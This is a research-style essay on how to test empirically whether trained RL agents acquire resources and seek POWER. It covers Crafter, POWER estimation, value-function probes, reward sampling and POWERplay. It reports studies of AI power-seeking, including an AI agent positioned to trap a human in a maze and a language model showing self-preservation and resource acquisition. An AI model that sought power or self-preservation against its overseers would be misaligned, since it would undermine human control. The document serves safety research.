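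In Crafter, diamond can serve as a control of this kind. It is the rarest material in the game and has no use once collected, whereas wood goes into seven things that the player can make or place, stone into four, coal and iron into two each, and a sapling into one. A skilled exploration agent that kept gathering diamonds would therefore be seeking rarity or variety rather than resources, though Hafner's exploration agents never collected any. Counting recipes misses some uses. The wooden pickaxe isn't an ingredient in anything, but the player can't mine stone without it, so the count should also include the materials that a tool makes available.

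*Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* also scores an item's unfamiliarity as √(ln T / (t + 1)), where T is the number of attempts so far and t is the number of times the player has chosen that item. After 100 attempts, an item the player has never tried scores 2.1, while one it has tried 20 times scores 0.5. With both scores for every item, one can test which better predicts what an agent picks up.

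A grey pebble that looks dull to the experimenter could still produce a large prediction error, which the experimenter can check by reading the agent's bonus when the pebble comes into view. An agent may also ignore the pebble because it never learned what the pebble does. If an agent rewarded for opening the rooms ignores it too, the pebble's use is too hard to learn and the test doesn't measure acquisition. Agents will also pick up more of whatever lies near their usual path, so items should swap places between episodes.

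### Estimate POWER with and without the item

Recipe counts are a rough guide to how much an item widens an agent's options. A more principled measure is POWER, the average over reward functions of how well an optimal agent could do from a given state. To estimate it, an experimenter saves the game and makes two copies that differ only in whether the agent has the item. The experimenter then draws many reward functions at random, finds the best achievable value for each one in both copies, and averages the values within each copy.

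Turner gives a bound on how many draws this takes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that an estimate from n draws is wrong by ε or more is at most

2 × exp(−2nε²)

So 738 draws are enough to estimate one state's POWER to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. But an item may change POWER by much less than 0.05. The torch in the earlier example changes it by at most 0.01. Estimating POWER to within 0.001 by the same method would take about 1.8 million draws.

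Using the same reward functions for both copies avoids most of this work. For each reward function, the difference between having the torch and not having it is at most 0.01 in either direction. The differences lie within a range of 0.02, so the same 738 draws are enough to estimate their average to within 0.001.

An agent's POWER after picking up an item should be compared with the POWER it would have had at that moment if it had left the item alone. Comparing it with the agent's POWER before the pickup can give the wrong answer. At the pickaxe fork, an agent that maximises average reward can still reach all eight outcomes, so its POWER is 8/9. Taking the pickaxe lowers this to 5/6, but going on without it would lower it further, to 2/3. Turner proves more generally that when γ is 1, an agent can't expect any action to raise its POWER, because its present POWER already includes everything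 it can reach.

The choice of reward functions can also make a useless item appear to increase POWER. Suppose an agent can settle in a meadow or on a beach and may be carrying a useless trinket, which it can throw away but never recover. If the state records the inventory and every state has its own random reward, the agent has four final outcomes with the trinket and two without, so its POWER is 4/5 with the trinket and 2/3 without. A control item that opens nothing will expose this error, because carrying it should not raise the agent's estimated POWER. Drawing reward functions that ignore the inventory removes the effect.

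One should also repeat the estimate at several discount rates, because the action that leads to more POWER can be different for a short-sighted agent and a far-sighted one, as in an example Turner gives. A later fall in POWER doesn't show that the agent wasn't seeking it, since an agent may gain POWER in order to use it up, as people earn money to spend it. For example, an agent that turns a large stock of wood into a house may have gained POWER by collecting the wood and then used it up by building.

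In a small grid world, a computer can find the optimal values exactly. Full Crafter has far too many states for this, so an experimenter would have to train agents on the sampled reward functions and use the values they achieve. If those agents have not learned to use the pickaxe, it will seem worthless. An estimated value that keeps rising as the agents train longer is the sign of this problem.

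### Read the agent's own valuation

POWER measures what an item is worth across many reward functions, not what it is worth to the agent that picked it up. Many agents estimate the latter with a value function, a network that predicts how much discounted reward the agent will collect from its present situation.

Naderi and colleagues examined the value function of their reward-trained Crafter agent. They recorded 10,000 episodes and took one early and one late moment from each. They then swapped the two moments' inventories, left everything else unchanged and recomputed the network's predictions.

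In 89.1 per cent of episodes, the late inventory lowered the predicted value of both moments. An agent that valued resources in general ought to prefer the late inventory, which usually holds more materials and better tools. Naderi and colleagues explain that the game rewards each achievement only once and the agent has no memory, so a full inventory is its best sign that it has already collected most of the reward.

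This agent still valued particular tools when it could use them. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments when the agent was about to mine its first diamond of the episode, and edited the scene to remove the diamond, the iron pickaxe or both. In 95.6 per cent of cases, the network gave the highest value to the unedited scene, which had both. The network also usually valued nearby water most when the agent was thirsty and in poor health.

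A large inventory can raise an agent's POWER while lowering the agent's own expected reward. The agent gathered many resources because it was rewarded for gathering, so it would be wrong to infer from its inventory that it valued having them.

The study covers only one agent from one training run, and that agent would rarely have encountered an early scene with a late inventory. The diamond test uses only moments just before a success, so it doesn't show whether the agent values a pickaxe when no diamond is near. Naderi and colleagues also found abundant materials hard to test. With stone in view, the network's value estimate was typically lower with a wooden pickaxe than without one, because the effect of a fuller inventory outweighed the pickaxe's usefulness.

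The same method would work on an exploration agent, whose value function predicts future novelty. If adding a pickaxe to its inventory raised the prediction, the agent might have learned that pickaxes lead to new things, or the picture of the pickaxe might simply look unusual. In the second case, a useless item that looked equally unusual would raise the prediction just as much. The agent also may not act on what its value function predicts.

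### Measure what the agent gives up

If an agent picks up wood on its way to somewhere else, that is very weak evidence that it was seeking wood. The strongest behavioural evidence that an agent is seeking an item is that it gives up time, safety or other reward to get it. Psychologists measure human motivation in a similar way, with what Everitt and colleagues call progress ratio tasks, in which each further reward of the same size requires more work. The point at which someone stops shows how much the reward is worth to them.

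For a game agent, the experimenter can place the item further and further off its path and record the longest detour it will make. The agent's own objective sets a fair price. Suppose that an exploration agent earns a steady bonus where it is, that a pickaxe would raise this bonus by half for good, and that it earns nothing during a detour of k steps. The detour is worthwhile as long as

1.5 × γᵏ > 1

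With γ = 0.99, this holds for up to 40 steps. An agent that turns back after 40 steps is seeking the pickaxe only as a means to novelty, whereas one that regularly walks 100 steps for it is going farther than its present objective justifies, which the definition of resource acquisition requires.

Giving up some reward to gain POWER makes sense in one case, when an agent doesn't yet know its true reward function but may learn it at any step. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) shows that the best policy for such an agent trades average reward against POWER. The balance depends on the chance of learning the reward at each step. Researchers often train exploration agents so that they can take on tasks later, but an agent whose training includes only the exploration bonus has no reason to prepare for those tasks.

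Detours are hard to interpret as a measure of how much an exploring agent values an item, because the agent may be more interested in the route. If it takes the same detour when the item is absent, it wasn't doing so to get the item. The exploration bonus also shrinks from one trial to the next, which makes the longest detour the agent will take for the item seem to change, so the experimenter should stop all learning during the test. An agent with a poor value function may take too long a detour by mistake, but it should then do the same for useless control items.

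An agent may also persist out of habit. Everitt and colleagues point out that a language model may keep repeating an action because it is stuck in a loop, and that counting repetitions can't distinguish this from deliberate effort. For a game agent, experimenters can change the rules so that the pickaxe no longer opens anything, let the agent experience the change, and then test it again. If it still walks 100 steps for the pickaxe, it probably learned a routine rather than the value of having a tool.

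## Designing an experiment that varies the reward function

The theorems are about shares of reward functions, so to test whether trained agents follow them, an experimenter has to train many agents in the same world, each on its own reward function, and count how many survive and how many take the tool. Full Crafter has too many states to list, and its players start again after dying, so the test needs a smaller world in which death is final.

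### A small world

Suppose an agent starts in a clearing of nine cells, with a pickaxe in one cell and a gate in another. After 12 steps the clearing floods, and the agent drowns unless it is at the gate. An agent at the gate goes through and settles permanently in the meadow, the beach or, if it has the pickaxe, one of three caves, whichever it chooses. The clearing gives no reward, but each outcome gives its own reward at every step from then on.

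These are the same eight outcomes as at the pickaxe fork. With independent random rewards, survival is therefore again optimal for 7/8 of reward functions, and taking the pickaxe for 5/8. The world has 224 states (nine cells, with or without the pickaxe, at 12 time steps, plus the eight outcomes), so a computer can find the exact optimal policy for any reward function.

The flood makes every outcome begin at the same moment, so the prediction doesn't depend on the discount rate.

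Using an end-of-episode signal to make death final would build a preference about death into the rewards, as with the curious agents. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, for example, no agent would choose death, and the predicted share taking the pickaxe would rise from 5/8 to 5/7. To avoid this, death needs a reward drawn in the same way as the others, and the agent must keep receiving it. The program can still restart the world for the next training episode, as long as the learning algorithm doesn't count rewards from after the restart.

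Agents might also take the pickaxe because it lies on their way to the gate. A test for this can use a reversed version of the world, where the pickaxe is so heavy that an agent carrying it can reach only two places, while an agent without it can reach five. The pickaxe looks the same and lies in the same cell, but taking it is now better under only 2/8 of reward functions.

### How many reward functions

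Suppose the predicted share is p₁ and the share under the null hypothesis, which says there is no tendency, is p₀. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, an experimenter needs roughly

n = [1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

reward functions. With p₁ = 5/8 and p₀ = 1/2, this gives 124. The table compares this with some alternatives.

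| Comparison | Prediction | Null hypothesis | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 5/8 take the pickaxe | 1/2 | 124 |
| Survivors only | 5/7 take the pickaxe | 1/2 | 41 survivors, so about 47 agents |
| Original world against reversed world | 5/8 against 2/8 | No difference | 27 in each world |
| No flood, four extra steps to fetch the pickaxe, γ = 0.99 | 55% take the pickaxe | 1/2 | About 670 |

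Counting only survivors is closer to the theorems, which compare options in pairs. The reversed world is probably the best choice, because it needs fewer than half as many agents as the basic design and also tests whether the item itself attracts them.

The 124 reward functions have to be drawn separately, because many agents with the same reward function still count as one case. Permutations of a single reward function aren't independent, but they can remove some of the chance variation. Rotating eight different rewards through the eight outcomes, one place at a time, gives eight reward functions, and each outcome is the best under exactly one of them. Optimal agents therefore take the pickaxe in exactly five of the eight cases, whatever the reward values are. With 16 such sets, 128 optimal agents would take exactly 80 pickaxes, so any other total must come from the training. The experimenter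 should then treat each set of eight as one observation.

In a less regular world, where counting outcomes does not give the predicted share, one can estimate it by sampling reward functions and computing the optimal policy for each. By the bound from Turner that also applies to POWER, 473 draws are enough to estimate the share to within 0.0625 with 95 per cent confidence.

The amount of training is manageable even in Crafter. Lidayan and colleagues trained each of their agents for 1 million steps, so 124 agents would need 124 million steps.

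### Results that would count against the hypothesis

For a given set of rewards, a calculation is enough to test the usefulness part of the practical hypothesis, because a perfect maximiser must match the computed share. Training tests the discovery part, which can fail even when agents perform very well.

Suppose trained agents take the pickaxe only if its best outcome gives over 0.1 more reward per step than any outcome available without it, perhaps because they learn the simpler routes first and then stop looking. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, these agents earn about 99 per cent of what optimal agents earn, but only 43 per cent of them take the pickaxe, compared with 62.5 per cent of optimal agents. With a margin of 0.2, the share falls to 29 per cent. Agents can therefore earn high reward without showing the tendency.

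To recognise this kind of failure, the experimenter also has to know which outcomes the agents can reach. One check is to train eight extra agents, each rewarded for just one of the outcomes, and see whether every agent reaches the outcome it is rewarded for.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| About 5/8 take the pickaxe, and about 2/8 in the reversed world | Trained agents discover when the tool is useful |
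| Half or fewer take it, though agents earn nearly all available reward and pass every check | Evidence against the discovery part |
| Few take it, and agents rewarded only for a cave don't reach one | Weak training |
| About 5/8 take it in both worlds | The item or its position attracts agents, whatever it opens |
| Most drown, including agents rewarded only for the meadow | Weak training, since drowning is what happens to an agent that learns nothing |

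The experimenter should also record these shares at several points in training, because the answer may change. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan and Tanwisuth (2026) measured how often the language model OLMo-3 showed instrumental behaviour, such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, before and during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The rate was 25.0 per cent before this training, rose to 46.1 per cent near step 200 and ended at 11.8 per cent. Stopping at step 200 would have suggested that the training makes the behaviour more common, while the final model suggests the opposite. The study varies the amount of training and not the reward function, so it can't show what share of reward functions would produce the behaviour.

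Nobody seems to have published the full experiment, which is to train agents on a large random sample of reward functions and count how many survive and take tools.

### Exploring once, then planning for every reward

Exploration agents can help by gathering information about the world that is useful for any reward function. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into two phases. In the exploration phase, an agent acts without reward and records what happens. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from those records alone.

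Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and each time step, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an existing learning method to find policies that get there.
2. It repeatedly picks one of these policies at random, runs it, and records the states and actions.
3. It estimates from the records how likely each action is to lead to each next state.
4. For each reward function, a standard planning method computes a policy from these estimates.

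The guarantee is strong. With probability at least 1 − p, every policy computed in this way has an expected total reward within ε of the best possible. This holds for any number of reward functions, even if someone chooses each one after seeing the results of the last. The number of exploration episodes needed is at most

c × [H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε]

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an episode, c a constant and ι a logarithmic factor. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can do better than about S²AH²/ε² in the hardest worlds. Learning a policy for one known reward function takes about SAH²/ε², so preparing for every reward costs roughly S times as much.

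These bounds are far higher than necessary for the world with the flood. Jin and colleagues let the rules depend on the time step, so the clock needn't be part of the state and S is 26. With five actions, 24-step episodes and ε = 0.12, the first term alone comes to about 2 trillion episodes before multiplying by c and ι. But nothing in this world is random, so an agent learns everything by trying each action once in each state at each step, which is at most 3,120 combinations. The bounds are so high because they also have to cover worlds where outcomes are random and some states are hard to reach.

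A policy within ε of the best may still make the wrong choice about the pickaxe. If the agent collects its reward for 12 steps after the flood, an ε of 0.12 lets it pick an outcome worth up to 0.01 less per step than the best. With eight rewards drawn uniformly, the top two are that close in about 8 per cent of draws, so the policy could choose wrongly in at most that share of cases.

*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes a simpler algorithm that needs fewer episodes and is designed to directly reduce the error in the estimated value of any policy under any reward. An experimenter who will use only N reward functions can reduce the number of episodes further. According to *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang and colleagues found a method for this case in which the bound on the number of episodes grows with S instead of S², and only with the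 logarithm of N. Going from 124 reward functions to 248 would raise that bound by 14 per cent.

This kind of explorer deliberately drowns, because death is one of the states it has to learn to reach. It also takes the pickaxe in some episodes and leaves it in others. This behaviour isn't evidence about whether most reward functions favour survival or tools. We can test that in the planning phase by counting how many of the policies computed for different rewards keep the agent alive and how many take the pickaxe.

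The agents in Atari and Crafter have no such guarantee, but some of them could play the same role. Plan2Explore already learns a model of its environment, so an experimenter could let it explore Crafter once and then train policies for many reward functions inside that model. However, all the policies would share the model's mistakes. If the explorer never found iron, no reward function could produce an agent that makes an iron pickaxe, and all 124 policies would fail in the same way. Running several independent explorations and training policies from each would therefore be better.

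### Varying the amount of exploration

An experimenter can use a reward-free explorer to test Turner and Tadepalli's idea that better exploration strengthens power-seeking tendencies. The experimenter stops exploration at several points and plans for the same reward functions each time.

Turner and Tadepalli analysed a simple case of learning in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five possible first actions, one of which is climbing down. A learning algorithm estimates the reward for each action by trial and settles on the one that looks best. With enough trials, it almost certainly tries every action and then behaves like a perfect maximiser. They show that the permutations of the rewards that favour one of the other four actions outnumber those that favour climbing down by at least four to one.

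In the clearing, the share of agents taking the pickaxe should rise towards 5/8, as it did at the fork. Because the reward functions stay the same throughout, we can also predict that finding another cave will never give an agent a reason to abandon a plan to take the pickaxe, though it may give an agent a reason to adopt one. If an agent does abandon that plan after the explorer finds a new cave, there is an error in the planning.

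However, more exploration doesn't always strengthen the tendency. Suppose the outcomes that need the pickaxe are easy to find, but the two places an agent can reach without it are behind a lock that opens only after an unlikely series of moves. An explorer that hasn't opened the lock knows of death and five outcomes with the pickaxe, so 5/6 of agents should take the pickaxe. Once the explorer finds the two places behind the lock, the share falls to 5/8. An experiment should include both worlds, because a rising share in the first might only reflect which outcomes the designer made hard to find.

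### The POWERplay experiments

The closest existing work varies the reward function but computes the agents' policies instead of training them through trial and error. Edouard Harris and Simon Suo estimated POWER in small grid worlds using POWERplay, software that Gladstone AI later released to the public. POWERplay samples many reward functions, drawing the reward for every state independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It computes an optimal policy for each reward function from the known rules of the grid, then averages the resulting values.

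In the single-agent experiments, Harris mapped POWER across a maze. An agent that gave almost no weight to rewards beyond the next step (γ = 0.01) had the most POWER at junctions and the least at dead ends. For a far-sighted agent (γ = 0.99), POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, put two agents with unrelated rewards in a maze of 31 cells, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. For each of the human's sampled reward functions, Harris and Suo computed the human's best policy, held that policy fixed, and computed the AI's best policy against it. Each agent could occupy any cell, which gave 961 joint states, and they calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across these states.

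| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

A negative correlation means states that give one agent more POWER tend to give the other less. When far-sighted agents couldn't share a cell, the AI's POWER was highest where it could soon trap the human in a dead-end corridor. This effect appeared fairly suddenly at discount rates above about 0.9.

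Harris goes too far in concluding that the results are "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis". POWER is a property of a state and a set of reward functions, so a map of POWER shows where an agent could do well under many different rewards, but not where agents go. The optimal action doesn't always lead to the state with the most POWER, as the example with the northern routes showed. The policies also came from the known rules of the maze, so no agent had to discover anything. Clark cites this work as a case where researchers have measured power-seeking, but they measured something closer to an incentive.

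Harris and Suo are more cautious elsewhere, calling their examples anecdotal and far short of a systematic study. Gladstone AI describes the results as "suggestive". In a discussion of the first post, Harris suggests letting agents act and plotting their POWER at each state they visit, which would come closer to observing power-seeking. He expects POWER to rise as agents move to junctions and fall as they head for their goals. He also proposes adding a death state that agents can't leave. Both experiments would fit easily into the design above.

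The correlations also depend on an unusual choice of rewards. Each agent had a separate random reward for every joint state, so when the AI moved, the human's rewards for every cell changed, even if the two never touched. If each agent's reward depended only on its own position, and agents could share a cell, neither would affect the other's rewards or movements, and the correlation between their POWER across the 961 states would be exactly zero. So the −0.54 and −0.32 in the middle column come entirely from the way the rewards were drawn. The corridor result depends less on this choice, since blocking a corridor limits the other agent's movement whatever the rewards are.

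### Which rewards to draw

The hardest choice in designing the experiment is the distribution of rewards. Drawing each state's reward independently from a uniform distribution matches the examples in the theorems and makes the predictions easy to calculate. But hardly anyone would train an agent on rewards assigned at random to every state, so the result may be weak evidence about agents in practice.

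Harris and Suo point out that real rewards are often sparse or follow power laws, with a few very large values, and suggest testing such distributions. In the clearing, the choice of distribution would make no difference, because the predicted share is 5/8 for any continuous distribution with independent draws. The choice matters when the pickaxe takes time to fetch. In the earlier example, with γ = 0.99 and 50 extra steps, the share was 14 per cent for uniform rewards. It rises to 38 per cent for a heavy-tailed distribution (Fréchet with exponent 2), because the best outcome is more often so much better than the rest that it is worth the wait.

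How coarsely rewards are rounded also affects the result. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that all goals consistent with training are equally likely. It isn't obvious what "equally likely" means when there are infinitely many reward functions, so the paper suggests limiting the range of rewards and rounding them to make the set finite. If we round so coarsely that each of the eight outcomes is worth either 0 or 1, there are 256 possible reward functions. The pickaxe is strictly necessary for the best outcome under 31 of them and a mistake under 7, and the other 218 are ties. The tendency remains, at more than 4 to 1, but in 85 per cent of cases the reward doesn't determine what the agent does, so its behaviour would depend on the training method and on which route is easier to learn.

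To learn what happens in practice, an experimenter could ask people who haven't heard of the hypothesis to write reward functions for the game. Functions written by the same person won't be independent, because one person's ideas tend to be similar. If 31 people each wrote four, the resulting 124 functions would be less informative than 124 independent ones. If the resulting choices had a correlation of 0.3 within each person, the experiment would need about 236 functions to make up the difference.

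The experimenter could then train agents both on the written reward functions and on permutations of them, which assign the same numbers to different outcomes. If 40 per cent of agents took the pickaxe under the original rewards and 62 per cent under the permuted ones, the theorems would be right about the permutations but a poor guide to the rewards that people write. The difference would measure the effect of designers' choices, which Thorstad says the theorems ignore. If the two shares were about equal, his objection would be much weaker, at least for this game and these designers.

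Designers also change a reward function when they dislike what the agent does. Jin and colleagues give this trial and error as a reason to explore without a reward, and their guarantee covers reward functions chosen in response to earlier results. An experimenter could therefore show each designer the computed behaviour, let them revise the reward function, then compute a new policy from the same records. Comparing the first and final versions would show whether designers remove unwanted survival and tool-taking or leave them in because they don't notice.
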